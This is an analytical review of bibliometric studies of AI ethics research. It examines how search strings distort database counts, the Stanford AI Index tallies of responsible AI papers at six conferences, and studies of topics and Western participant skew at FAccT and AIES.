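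The leading author by h-index in Web of Science is X. X. Zhu, with 66 articles, but Zhu is not among the leading authors in Scopus. An author's h-index is the largest number h such that h of the author's papers have at least h citations each. Zhu works on satellite images at the Technical University of Munich, which ranks second among institutions in Web of Science and eighth in Scopus. *IEEE Transactions on Geoscience and Remote Sensing* is also among the leading journals in Web of Science. The likely reason for the difference between the databases is that the full name of Zhu's laboratory for AI in Earth observation included the word "ethics", and authors repeated that name in their funding acknowledgments.

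A second error seems to come from the search term "moral*", which matches the surname Moral. S. Moral-Garcia and J. Abellan stand out in the Web of Science collaboration network but not in the Scopus one. Moral is a Spanish name, which may partly explain why Spain's total is 2,855 in Web of Science and 803 in Scopus, and why the University of Granada ranks fourth in Web of Science but is not among the leading institutions in Scopus. Both errors would occur if the Web of Science search covered every field of the record, including names and acknowledgements. The search probably caused at least some of the gaps between the databases, which Tararina and colleagues attribute to differences in coverage.

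*BMJ Open*, a medical journal, ranks third by number of articles in both databases. The abstracts of its study protocols have a standard heading, "Ethics and dissemination", under which researchers say who approved the trial. Any protocol that mentions AI would therefore match the search, even one about detecting eye disease that raises no ethical question about AI.

Tararina and colleagues count 9,291 Web of Science "articles" from the United States, 4,851 from China and 2,855 from Spain. These add up to 16,997, but the corpus has only 10,500 articles. International co-authorship can't explain the difference, since only 32 percent of the articles have authors in more than one country. The figures probably count each author's affiliation, so a paper with six American authors would add six to the American total. They can be used to rank countries roughly, but not to calculate each country's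 share of the literature.

Common names also make author rankings unreliable. "Wang, Y." has the most articles in both databases and the highest betweenness, a measure of how often an author lies on the shortest path between two others in the collaboration network. This entry is probably many researchers merged into one, although Tararina and colleagues describe Wang as an important bridge between research groups. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher with a rarer name, has a betweenness of zero.

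### How a large field becomes a few hundred records

The number of articles found depends on the search string. In *Responsible AI*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) first searched titles and keywords in Scopus and Web of Science for 14 terms, including "fair*", "bias", "privacy", "security" and "reliab*". They limited this search to the databases' AI categories and to articles from 2015 onwards, and found 17,799. They then searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Web of Science for the exact phrase "responsible AI" or "responsible artificial intelligence", and found 380.

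In the broad set, China and the United States together produced more than 40 percent of the articles, and half of the ten most productive institutions are Chinese. In the narrow set, the leading institutions are the University of Texas at Austin (16 articles), Australia's national research agency CSIRO (13) and Umeå University in Sweden (11), and none of the 16 institutions listed is Chinese. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of the West's ability to shape new theories and concepts. A simpler explanation is that the broad search collected much engineering work on privacy and security, to which Chinese universities contribute heavily, while "responsible AI" is a label that Western universities and companies such as Microsoft favour. The broad set would include a Chinese paper on removing bias from a classifier, but the narrow set would include it only if it used that phrase.

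Even the broad search has gaps. The string, as published, spells one term "transparan*", which does not match "transparency". Scopus supplied 12,952 records and Web of Science 10,043, but only about a quarter of the 18,298 articles in the merged set were in both databases.

Corpora usually shrink for several reasons at once. Researchers search one database, require an exact phrase, exclude some document types, and then remove papers after reading the abstracts. Many also add a second subject to the search. *AI Ethics in Real Life*, a post by the researchers behind a study of AI ethics and professional judgement, describes a corpus of 282 Scopus articles and conference papers from 2009 to 2025. That is fewer than a tenth of the articles Tararina and colleagues found in Scopus for 2024 alone.

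A small corpus may contain less noise. Floridi wrote 26 of the 9,860 articles in the large Scopus set, so a random sample of 234 would contain about 0.6 of his articles on average. Korobkova and colleagues' corpus of 234 contains four by him and four by Mariarosaria Taddeo, more than by any other author. Their search evidently favoured people who use the term "AI ethics" for their work.

The ranking is not meaningful below the first few places. David Schiff is third, with three papers. The next seven authors have two each and are listed alphabetically, from Akiya to Charisi, so the chart almost certainly leaves out others with two papers whose names come later in the alphabet. One more paper would have tied any of these authors with Schiff.

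The following two tables put the searches side by side. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Corpus | Database | Search | Years | Records | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Microsoft Academic Graph | artificial intelligence and ethics | 1952–2021 | 1,585 | 5% a year from the 2000s to the 2010s |
| Tararina and colleagues | Web of Science | AI or chatbots, with ethics, morals or social impact | 2020–2025 | 10,500 | 60% a year, 2020–2024 |
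| Tararina and colleagues | Scopus | the same | 2020–2025 | 9,860 | 62% a year, 2020–2024 |
| Korobkova and colleagues | Scopus | phrases such as "AI ethics" | 2012–2024 | 234 | 31% a year, 2020–2024 |
| *AI Ethics in Real Life* | Scopus | AI ethics and professional judgement | 2009–2025 | 282 | expansion after 2021 |
| Zhang and colleagues, broad | Scopus and Web of Science | 14 terms within AI categories | 2015–2023 | 17,799 | faster after 2020 |
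| Zhang and colleagues, narrow | Web of Science | "responsible AI" | 2015–2023 | 380 | upswing from 2021 |
| Yu and Yu | Web of Science | AI, ethics, and education, teaching or learning | to 2021 | 880 | – |

| Corpus | Leading journals or series | Leading authors | Leading countries | Clusters or main themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, *International Journal of Robotics Research* | Khatib, Verner | US, UK, China | robotics, curriculum |
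| Tararina and colleagues, Web of Science | *AI & Society*, *IEEE Access*, *BMJ Open* | Zhu, Floridi, Wang | US, UK, China | four clusters, led by technology, ethics and management |
| Tararina and colleagues, Scopus | *AI & Society*, *IEEE Access*, *BMJ Open* | Floridi, Taddeo, Wang | US, UK, China | two clusters, the larger one medical |
| Korobkova and colleagues | *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, *AI & Society* | Floridi, Taddeo, Schiff | US, UK, India | bias, fairness, privacy, generative AI |
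| Zhang and colleagues, broad | *Information Sciences*, *AI & Society* | – | China, US, India | machine learning, privacy, security, encryption, ethics |
| Zhang and colleagues, narrow | – | – | US, UK, Australia | no clear clusters |
| Yu and Yu | *Nature*, *JAMA*, *Science* (by citations received) | Floridi, Taddeo, Geis, Kohli | US, England, Germany | – |

The author rankings use h-index for Tararina and colleagues, citations for Yu and Yu, and number of papers for the others.

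### Journals, authors and works that recur

*AI & Society* is the only journal near the top of nearly every list. It has 388 articles in the large Web of Science set, 329 in the Scopus set, 280 in the broad set of Zhang and colleagues and 13 in the small set of Korobkova and colleagues, but it never accounts for more than 6 percent of a corpus. Tararina and colleagues found articles in about 3,500 sources in each database, so a researcher who followed only the best-known journals would miss most of the literature. *Ethics and Information Technology*, *Science and Engineering Ethics* and *Big Data & Society* also rank well in both of their databases.

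Floridi and Taddeo recur among authors, as does the University of Oxford among institutions. The United States is first or second in every country ranking, and the United Kingdom is second in most of them. China's place depends on the search: first in the broad responsible AI set, third in three others, and absent from the leading countries that Korobkova and colleagues name. (Databases also cover some conference papers poorly, which affects countries whose researchers publish mainly at conferences.)

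Other names appear in only one list. Khatib and Verner lead in Microsoft Academic Graph, while Zhu, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand lead in Web of Science. Pennycook and Rand study why people believe and share false news. When an author leads one list and is missing from the others, the search usually explains this better than the author's influence on AI ethics does.

Rankings by citations favour researchers who co-wrote a handful of papers with many authors. In Scopus, the two most cited articles, published in 2021 and 2023 by Yogesh Dwivedi and a large group of co-authors, have 1,863 and 1,791 citations, or 3,654 together. P. Walton and P. Jones, ninth and tenth by total citations, have 3,656 and 3,655, so almost all of their citations must come from these two papers. Several authors just above them have only slightly higher totals. Floridi, who has the highest h-index in Scopus, is 20th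 by citations.

The 2021 article is missing from the most cited works in Web of Science, and the 2023 one has a third fewer citations there. An article on ChatGPT and cheating at universities by Debby Cotton and two colleagues receives 287 citations a year in Web of Science and 383 in Scopus. The ten most cited works in the corpus of Chuang and colleagues include none of these and appeared mostly in medical, biological and engineering journals. The most cited works therefore vary by database and corpus. The 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues may come closest to being a shared classic. Yu and Yu included it in their close reading, and both Tararina and Korobkova cite it in their own text.

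### Recurring themes and the spread into applied fields

Privacy, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and accountability appear in most of the studies, whatever the database, but their relative prominence varies with the search. Zhang and colleagues included "security" and "privacy" among their search terms and found that these two subjects dominated. In their corpus, machine learning was most closely tied to explainability, discrimination and bias, while cloud computing and blockchain research was tied to accountability.

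Generative AI is the main new topic. Tararina and colleagues mapped groups of keywords by how strongly the terms in each group connect to the rest of the field (centrality) and to each other (density). "ChatGPT" and "generative AI" have high centrality and low density in both databases, which fits a subject that many researchers have taken up but that is not yet an established specialism. "Deep learning" shows the reverse pattern in Web of Science, with dense internal links and few connections to the ethics literature. "Responsibility" and "machine ethics" are near the corner for emerging or declining themes. The map doesn't show which they are because it covers a single period, but machine ethics was already an established topic in the 2000s, so decline is more likely.

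Some of the contrasts between the databases are less meaningful. Tararina and colleagues infer from the centrality of "human" and "article" in Scopus that its literature focuses more on human–AI interaction. But indexers routinely attach these tags to medical papers, along with "female", "male" and "aged", which are in the same cluster. Tararina and colleagues also suggest that "ChatGPT" is marginal in the Web of Science keyword network because that database is slower to index new work. But the spelling "artificial-intelligence" in that network suggests that they used Keywords Plus, terms that Clarivate takes from the titles of the works an article cites. A new word can appear among these terms only once researchers start citing papers with it in the title.

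There is good evidence that AI ethics research has moved into applied fields. *AI Ethics in Real Life* found that growth after 2021 came with a shift towards the social sciences, education, health care and management. Health care papers had the highest citation impact, and keywords increasingly concerned trust, professional judgement and collaboration between people and AI. Chuang and colleagues found that by 2020–2021 sociology had become the second most common discipline in their corpus, behind engineering and computer science, which had led since the 1980s. In the large Scopus set, "higher education" and ChatGPT are both main themes, and the journal *Education and Information Technologies* has 57 articles. Bibliometric studies have also begun to focus on applied fields. *Bibliometric Analysis of Ethical AI* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) mapped the ethics of AI in health care, and Güler's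 *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Ethics* analysed 1,307 Web of Science documents on education.

The 880 records that Yu and Yu collected on AI ethics in education show both the growth in research and the difficulty of measuring it. Their repeat search at the end of 2022 found few papers before 2017 and almost twice as many in 2019 as in 2018. But only 54 of the 880 records (6 percent) were categorized as educational research, compared with 143 in artificial intelligence. The citation rankings are also a poor guide to the leading researchers on AI ethics in schools. The five most cited authors after Floridi and Taddeo were J. Raymond Geis, Marc Kohli, Nabile Safdar, Jacob Jaremko and An Tang, who all work in radiology, and the most cited sources were *Nature* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

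Yu and Yu then read 25 works more closely, including Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, and collected written opinions from 33 graduate students. They concluded that AI ethics in education essentially consists of deontology (duty-based ethics), utilitarianism and virtue, and that its principles include transparency, fairness and privacy. These conclusions could apply equally to AI ethics in any other field, and they reflect the choice of 25 works more than the 880 records.

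### The criticism of routine bibliometric studies

Free software can now turn a database export into rankings and maps within minutes, so many more researchers can produce a bibliometric study than could twenty years ago. Haghani (2023), in *What makes an informative and publication-worthy scientometric analysis of literature*, links this to the large number of similar papers across the sciences and sets out criteria for judging them. By these criteria, an informative study needs a reason to exist, a well-chosen scope, a sound search, and careful presentation and interpretation of the results. The paper also covers common errors and ends with a checklist for authors, reviewers and editors.

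Bibliometric studies of AI ethics include failures at most of these stages. The most common weakness is the search. A researcher can test a search by reading a few hundred of the records it returns and counting how many are about AI ethics, as Avelar and colleagues did for an earlier keyword list. Neither Chuang and colleagues nor Tararina and colleagues report doing so. A quicker test, which takes a few minutes, is to look up the leading authors. Khatib builds robots and Zhu studies satellite images, and either fact should have led the researchers to recheck their search string.

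Researchers can misinterpret their results when they calculate whatever the data allow. Chuang and colleagues divided each country's number of papers by its score for progress on the United Nations' sustainable development goals. The United Kingdom had 80 papers and a score of about 80, so they inferred that it cares about equally for AI ethics and sustainable development. They inferred that China, Japan and Germany, whose ratios were below 1, care more about sustainability. The ratio doesn't measure this, because it depends on how many papers the database covers. If the database had covered twice as many papers from each country, every ratio would have doubled.

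There are other reasons to doubt the paper by Korobkova and colleagues. The abstract dates the corpus to 2014–2024, but the results begin in 2012. Parts of the literature review and discussion refer to "your co-occurrence analysis" and "your data", as if someone had pasted in advice addressed to the researchers. These passages also describe rising modularity scores and clusters on governance that do not appear in the results section. The yearly counts may still be right.

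Errors also spread from one study to another. Tararina and colleagues cite the American share of 47.59 percent as a share of the whole literature, and they use the dominance of ten countries in the same corpus to support their own findings about geography. The agreement between the two studies only weakly confirms those findings, because one study has a robotics corpus and the other counts authors as articles.

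Still, nobody can read 10,000 articles, and counting them is the only practical way to learn that output grew more than sixfold in four years. That finding is fairly robust, because Web of Science and Scopus have different noise but nearly the same growth rates. A steady share of irrelevant papers would inflate the totals but not the growth rate. The rate could be too high only if the irrelevant share rose, which is possible, since more and more medical protocols mention AI. These studies are also good at showing where the literature is published and when a new word such as "ChatGPT" enters it. They are much weaker evidence of who matters in the field, although their rankings seem to show this.

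## Responsible AI papers at six leading AI conferences, 2019 to 2025

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which the large databases cover unevenly. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes a yearly count of responsible AI papers at six conferences. Four cover AI in general: AAAI, ICML, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The other two are FAccT and AIES.

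The AI Index team searches the conferences' websites and paper repositories for keywords, then checks the matching papers. The keyword list is longer than the list of 28 title words that researchers counted for the years before 2018. It has four groups: security, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and privacy and data governance. A paper can belong to several groups but is counted once in the total. Stanford HAI does not specify whether the search covers titles, abstracts or full texts.

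### Growth since 2019

| Year | Papers | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | – | – |
| 2020 | 489 | 160 | 49% |
| 2021 | 644 | 155 | 32% |
| 2022 | 696 | 52 | 8% |
| 2023 | 992 | 296 | 43% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 286 | 29% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 243 | 19% |

The total grew 4.6-fold in six years, a compound rate of about 29 percent a year, doubling about every 2.7 years. Starting from any year from 2020 to 2023 gives a similar rate, between 24 and 30 percent a year.

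Growth has slowed since 2023, both in percentage terms and in the number of papers added each year. The change from 2024 to 2025 is less certain than earlier ones because the team changed how it checks papers. For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), people verified every matching paper. For the next year's edition, people verified only the papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, and a large language model judged the rest from their titles and abstracts. The totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in both editions, so the team apparently used the new procedure only for 2025 papers.

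Stanford HAI gives no error rate for the model. If the new procedure accepted 5 percent more papers than the old one would have, actual growth in 2025 was 13 percent. If it accepted 5 percent fewer, growth was 25 percent. A slowdown is likely in either case, but its size is uncertain.

### The share of all accepted papers

In its online summary of the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI took the rise in 2024 as a sign that responsible AI was becoming more important within AI research. But the conferences were also growing, so the share of accepted papers is a better measure. This table combines figures from the 2025 and 2026 editions. A dash means neither edition includes a figure.

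| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | – | 13.4% | 8.0% |
| NeurIPS | 13.8% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| ICML | 3.4% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ICLR | – | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| FAccT | – | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| AIES | – | 63.3% | 54.7% |

The share of responsible AI papers was close to 8 percent at all four general conferences in 2025. The AI Index team describes this share as flat since 2019, apart from the fall at AAAI. That is fair if "flat" means that the share has not risen steadily, but it more than doubled at ICML in one year and fell by more than two fifths at NeurIPS in two years.

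In 2025 the share of papers on responsible AI fell at five of the six conferences and rose at ICLR by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The 19 percent growth in the number of these papers that year therefore came almost entirely from the conferences accepting more papers overall.

Some of the movement at single conferences looks like measurement error. NeurIPS had 105 papers on privacy and data governance in 2021, 48 in 2022, 160 in 2023 and 71 in 2024. Research on a topic rarely halves, triples and halves again within three years, especially at a growing conference. Changes in which papers the team could scrape, or in how strictly people checked them, would more easily produce such swings. Adding the six conferences together smooths out some of this noise, so the total is more reliable than any one conference's figures.

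The 2024 edition of the AI Index described the privacy papers it counted as "submissions", but the next edition gave the same numbers for accepted papers. The numbers are almost certainly for accepted papers, since conferences accept only a fraction of what they receive.

### Security and safety among the four subtopics

The subtopic counts add up to more than the total because some papers belong to several subtopics. The sum exceeded the total by 5 percent in 2019 and 15 percent in 2025, so papers now combine topics more often, or at least use keywords from more than one.

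| Year | Security and safety | Fairness and bias | Transparency and explainability | Privacy and data governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 162 | 57 | 89 | 39 |
| 2020 | 168 | 98 | 134 | 124 |
| 2021 | 215 | 150 | 189 | 150 |
| 2022 | 285 | 169 | 231 | 92 |
| 2023 | 276 | 212 | 393 | 213 |
| 2024 | 521 | 408 | 355 | 186 |
| 2025 | 641 | 462 | 405 | 248 |

The AI Index team writes in its 2026 edition that security and safety "has become the largest and fastest growing area". It was already the largest in 2019 and has led every year since except 2023, when transparency and explainability had 393 papers to its 276. Much of that exception came from NeurIPS, where transparency papers rose from 89 in 2022 to 183 in 2023, then fell to 83 in 2024. NeurIPS privacy papers swung similarly, so the 2023 lead may be due more to the data than to a shift in researchers' interests.

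Security and safety was the fastest-growing subtopic only by number of papers added. It gained 120 papers in 2025, more than any other subtopic, but that was growth of 23 percent, against 33 percent for privacy. From 2019 to 2025 it grew slowest in relative terms, roughly quadrupling while transparency grew 4.6-fold, privacy 6.4-fold and fairness 8-fold. Its share of responsible AI papers fell from 49 to 42 percent over those years, while the share for fairness and bias rose from 17 to 30 percent.

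These comparisons start from small numbers, which favours fairness. Between 2023 and 2025 the order was different, with security and safety growing 2.3-fold, fairness 2.2-fold and transparency barely at all. The first two nearly doubled in 2024 alone. The data therefore give little support to the idea that safety research is crowding out fairness research at these conferences.

The keywords may also exaggerate the lead of security and safety. That group includes the single words "safety", "security", "attacks" and "audits", which match a wide range of papers. The fairness group is mostly narrower phrases, such as "algorithmic fairness", "group fairness" and "bias mitigation". If these are matched literally, the search would miss a paper called "Fairness in ranking" unless it contained another keyword. Checking the matches can't recover papers the search missed, though it can remove irrelevant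 ones.

It is also unclear whether the published list is the one the team used. Stanford HAI gives "bias" as an example of an ambiguous keyword that people checked, but the list contains the word only within longer phrases.

The security and safety group includes fraud detection, forensic analysis and ordinary cybersecurity, but its keywords don't include "alignment" or "robustness". Interpretability, which many researchers class as AI safety, is in the transparency group. That group also includes "causality", a large topic in statistics that often has nothing to do with explaining AI systems. The 641 papers are therefore a poor estimate of how much AI safety research the conferences publish, and counts made by sorting papers with a language model give different results.

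### Testing the keywords on FAccT and AIES

FAccT and AIES specialise in research on AI's social and ethical effects, so nearly all their papers should count as responsible AI. This makes them a simple test of the search method, which identified 67 percent of FAccT papers and 55 percent of AIES papers as responsible AI in 2025. If every paper at these conferences belongs to the field, the method missed a third of the papers at FAccT and almost half at AIES.

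This is largely because of what the team chose to count. The paper count has no subtopics for accountability, human oversight, environmental sustainability or people's ability to make their own choices, although the team's own framework for responsible AI includes all four. "Accountability" is in FAccT's name but not on the keyword list, and "ethics" appears only in "data ethics" and "security ethics". A paper on who should be liable for a chatbot's advice, or on the water that data centres use, could easily contain none of the keywords.

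The missed papers matter for the 8 percent share at the general conferences. A measured share can be corrected with the search's precision and recall:

true share = measured share × precision / recall

With perfect precision, 8 percent would become 12 percent at the recall found at FAccT and about 15 percent at the recall found at AIES. If a tenth of the matches were irrelevant, the 12 percent would fall to just under 11 percent.

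These corrections are probably too large. FAccT and AIES publish work by lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, who often describe a problem without using technical terms. Papers at ICML or NeurIPS are more likely to contain phrases on the list, such as "differential privacy" or "adversarial attack". Recall should therefore be higher there, although nobody has measured it. FAccT and AIES can't be used to estimate the search's precision either, because they publish few irrelevant papers for the search to catch by mistake.

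The test does show that the method favours technical work. It undercounts research on law, labour, the environment and accountability more than research on attacks or privacy, so the four subtopics do not give a balanced picture of the field.

Recall also appears to be falling. At AIES, the recognised share dropped from 63 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2025, and at FAccT it fell by about two points. Researchers may have moved to subjects and terms that a fixed keyword list doesn't cover, or the language model may have excluded papers that people would have accepted. Either explanation would mean the count understates growth in 2025.

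### The reversal between the United States and China

In the 2026 edition, the United States' count fell by half, from 788 papers in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. The AI Index team calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's general lead in the volume and citations of AI research. China already held that lead before 2025, so it can't explain why the order changed in a single year.

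The previous edition gives different figures for 2024. A dash means that the 2026 edition does not state a revised number.

| Place | 2024, from the 2025 edition | 2024, from the 2026 edition | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| Singapore | 39 | – | 112 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | – | 103 |
| Hong Kong | 46 | – | 98 |
| Germany | 80 | – | 68 |
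| Canada | 55 | – | 54 |

Between the two editions, the 2024 count rose by 18 percent for the United States and 20 percent for China, although the total stayed at 1,278 papers. The team must have changed how it assigned papers to countries or corrected the affiliations it used. Neither edition's methodology appendix describes how the team assigns papers to countries.

The reversal appears with or without this revision, because the revision raised both countries' figures by about the same proportion. With the older figures for 2024, the United States would still fall by 41 percent and China would triple. But the revision shows that the country data can change substantially while the number of papers stays the same.

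A switch from full to fractional counting did not halve the American number. The counts for the ten leading places in 2025 add up to 1,811 papers, 290 more than that year's total of 1,521, so the team must count some papers for more than one place, as full counting does. Fractional counting, or crediting only the first author's country, could not produce a sum above the total. In the older figures for 2024, the counts for the ten leading places also add up to more than that year's total.

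If each paper counts once for every country in its author list, the number of papers with no American author rose from 490 in 2024 to 1,127 in 2025. That would mean American researchers took part in half as many responsible AI papers as in 2024, even though the conferences were expanding, while researchers elsewhere more than doubled their output without American co-authors. A real change that large in one year is possible but unlikely.

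The American count had already fallen sharply relative to the total in 2024. According to the 2025 edition, the United States had 3,158 papers from 2019 to 2024. Subtracting the 669 for 2024 leaves 2,489 for 2019 to 2023, equal to 79 percent of all responsible AI papers in those years. The American count then fell to 52 percent of the total in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025. Two such steep falls in a row suggest that the team's information on affiliations changed, for example because a conference website listed them differently or omitted some. Missing affiliations at a conference with many American authors would lower the American count without affecting the total number of papers.

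Part of the shift towards Asia is probably real, because missing American data would not explain why China gained 490 papers, Singapore's total almost tripled and Hong Kong's doubled. The ranking for 2025 may well be right too, since China would still lead even if American papers had been considerably undercounted. The halving of American output is much less credible. To settle the question, the team would need to recount both years from the same source of affiliations and report how many papers had no affiliation data.

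## Topics and authors at FAccT and AIES, the two AI ethics conferences

FAccT grew out of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that began at NeurIPS in 2014. The FAccT and AIES proceedings are small enough for researchers to read and study without a keyword search. The most detailed studies stop at 2021 or 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

### Three ways of sorting FAccT papers

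In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) downloaded 224 papers from 2018 to 2021, 186 of them full-length, and used three methods to find their main topics.

They first coded the papers by hand, using the three topics in the conference's name and subtopics from its calls for papers. After trying this scheme on a fifth of the papers, they added a fourth topic, long-term impact. A paper could belong to several topics, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

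| Topic | Share of papers | Most common subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% | discrimination between groups |
| Transparency | 26% | explainability |
| Accountability | 26% | professional codes and standards |
| Long-term impact | 17% | trust and disinformation |
| Other, such as privacy | 31% | – |

The papers on each topic covered only part of it. Most fairness papers compared outcomes between social groups, such as a model's loan approval rates for men and women. Few examined whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. Accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and contained little about regulation. The coders classed 61 percent of the papers as science or engineering, 30 percent as humanities, social sciences or arts, and 10 percent as law.

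The second method was a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same papers and estimates how much each paper uses each set. Researchers choose the number of topics and name them afterwards. Laufer and colleagues chose 22 and left one out of their charts because it consisted of words such as "may" and "should". Four of the others concerned fairness, each from a different angle, such as optimisation or sensitive attributes like race. Fairness and machine learning dominated every year, but legal, social science and ethics vocabulary became more common, and accountability became more prominent each year.

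For the third method, the researchers built a direct citation network of the FAccT papers, the works they cite and the works that cite them. They used a version of the Louvain method to divide this network into communities, then read the titles to name each one. These are the ten largest communities, with the most cited work in each.

| Community | Most cited work |
|---|---|
| Social science, ethics and accountability | Selbst and colleagues, on the mistakes designers make when they separate a system from its social setting |
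| Fairness and machine learning | Hardt, Price and Srebro, on equality of opportunity as a definition of fairness |
| Explainability | Ribeiro and colleagues, on explaining a model's individual predictions |
| Bias in word embeddings | Bolukbasi and colleagues, on gender stereotypes in the numerical representation of words |
| Bias in vision | Buolamwini and Gebru, on the errors of commercial gender classifiers |
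| Privacy and security | Dwork and colleagues, on protecting privacy by adding noise to data |
| Recommender systems | Koren and colleagues, on predicting what users will like |
| Sponsored search and news media | Kay and colleagues, on gender in image search results |
| Racial disparities | Hutchinson and Mitchell, on fifty years of research into fair tests |
| Strategic responses | Hardt and colleagues, on people who change their behaviour to satisfy a classifier |

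Only three of these ten works appeared at FAccT: those by Selbst, by Buolamwini and Gebru, and by Hutchinson and Mitchell. The network includes everything one citation away from a FAccT paper, so a large community can consist mainly of work published elsewhere. The existence of a recommender systems community, for instance, doesn't show that many FAccT papers were about recommender systems.

Fairness ranked first under all three methods, mainly fairness in machine learning. The citation network placed fairness and machine learning in one community, although the conference's stated aims cover social and technical systems in general. The topic model and the network also showed substantial work on law, social science and ethics. Their results differ from the hand coding on accountability. The coders found as many papers on accountability as on transparency, but in the network explainability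 had its own community, while accountability shared one with social science and ethics. Explainability was probably the more self-contained technical specialism.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies, because the same researchers chose the categories and labels each time. The 69 percent also doesn't represent AI ethics research as a whole, because researchers working on fairness had an obvious reason to send their papers to a conference with "fairness" in its name. Privacy, a leading theme in the database searches, was only part of the "other" category here.

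### What FAccT's own members criticise

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers of the conference, and 60 replied (6.5 percent). Three quarters of the respondents had a background in science or engineering. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Percentages from even a random sample of 60 could be off by about 12 points in either direction, and these people chose to answer, so the replies are useful for learning what complaints members have but not for estimating how many members share them.

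On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents gave FAccT an average of 3.95 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines. They gave peer review by people from different fields a lower average of 3.11. They rated work on new algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit but lower for social benefit and as a future priority.

In their written answers, some respondents complained that FAccT concentrated too much on machine learning, took American and Western values for granted, and gave technology companies too much influence. Others objected to open disdain for engineers, or to colleagues who judged research by its ideology. These complaints are hard to reconcile, since one group wanted more politics and another wanted less. But the complaints about narrow topics, Western values and company influence raise partly factual questions, which several researchers have tried to answer with data.

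### Borrowed datasets and Western participants

Many FAccT papers test a method on data that someone else collected. Among the 224 papers in their study, Laufer and colleagues found 75 that used an existing dataset and only 23 that used original empirical data. Adult Income, which contains American census records, appeared in 19 percent of the 75. COMPAS, a set of records on American defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, appeared in 17 percent, and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants, in 11 percent. Public datasets are free and let researchers compare their results with earlier ones, but papers that reuse the same dataset also study the same people.

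Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, examined where the people studied in FAccT papers live. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label psychologists use for the unusual populations on which much of their research depends. The researchers started with 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and wrote to the owners of 42 datasets for missing details. Nineteen replied, but the country remained unclear for nine of those datasets. After the researchers excluded abstracts, tutorials, data that did not describe people, and any paper whose participants they couldn't assign to a country, 128 papers remained.

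They used the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations to decide which countries are Western. It counts every member of the European Union as Western, but not Japan, South Korea, Chile or Argentina. They then compared FAccT with CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction, using data from an earlier study of CHI papers.

| Participants | FAccT, 2018–2022 | CHI, 2016–2020 |
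|---|---|---|
| Western countries only | 108 (84%) | 817 (76%) |
| Non-Western countries only | 9 (7%) | 197 (18%) |
| Both | 11 (9%) | 62 (6%) |
| Total | 128 | 1,076 |

Researchers could establish the participants' countries for 128 of the 416 FAccT papers. Of those 128, 108 (84 percent) had only Western participants, and 63 percent had only participants from the United States. The 108 papers make up 26 percent of all 416, and most of the remaining papers had no human participants, or none whose country could be established.

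Septiandri and colleagues also report that Americans made up 94 percent of all participants, but this figure is less meaningful because the researchers counted the people in a dataset again each time a paper used it. The 1,000 people in German Credit, which 13 papers used, were therefore counted as 13,000 of Germany's 15,750 participants.

To allow for population, they divided each country's share of papers by its share of the world's people. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The United States scored 10.85 and India 0.20. Iceland scored almost 94 from a single paper, so the ratio is not very informative for small countries.

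They then checked whether countries with high ratios were also more educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 to 0.36 for FAccT and 0.46 to 0.50 for CHI. FAccT therefore seems more Western than CHI but less tilted towards rich and educated countries. This is partly because the correlation uses only the order of the countries, so the United States would still rank near the top with half as many participants. The margins of error for the two conferences also overlap, so the difference in Western participants is the firmer result.

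The borrowed datasets are an obvious possible explanation for the Western skew, since 90 of the 128 papers relied on them entirely. The 35 papers whose authors had run their own interviews or surveys were slightly less Western, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there were too few of these papers to settle the question.

Research at ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media, is less Western. Some of the same researchers later found that 37 percent of ICWSM papers from 2018 to 2022 studied only Western populations, according to *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a history of the conference.

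### How concretely papers treat affected groups

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) checked whether 526 papers from FAccT and AIES, published from 2018 to 2021, closely examined how systems harm particular people. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, and two people independently annotated 91 percent of the papers.

The researchers first marked each paper as concrete or abstract. A concrete paper deals with an existing technology, a specific group or an actual situation. An abstract one treats fairness or harm mainly as mathematics, a thought experiment or a universal principle. They then rated each paper's attention to the unequal effects of AI systems on different groups as strong, medium, weak, "agnostic" (no mention of effects on people) or "inadequate" (a naive or harmful treatment). For papers rated strong, medium or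 weak, they also noted whether the authors named the affected groups.

| Share of papers | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, AIES | 38% | 51% | 32% | 64% |
| Concrete, FAccT | 56% | 49% | 68% | 54% |
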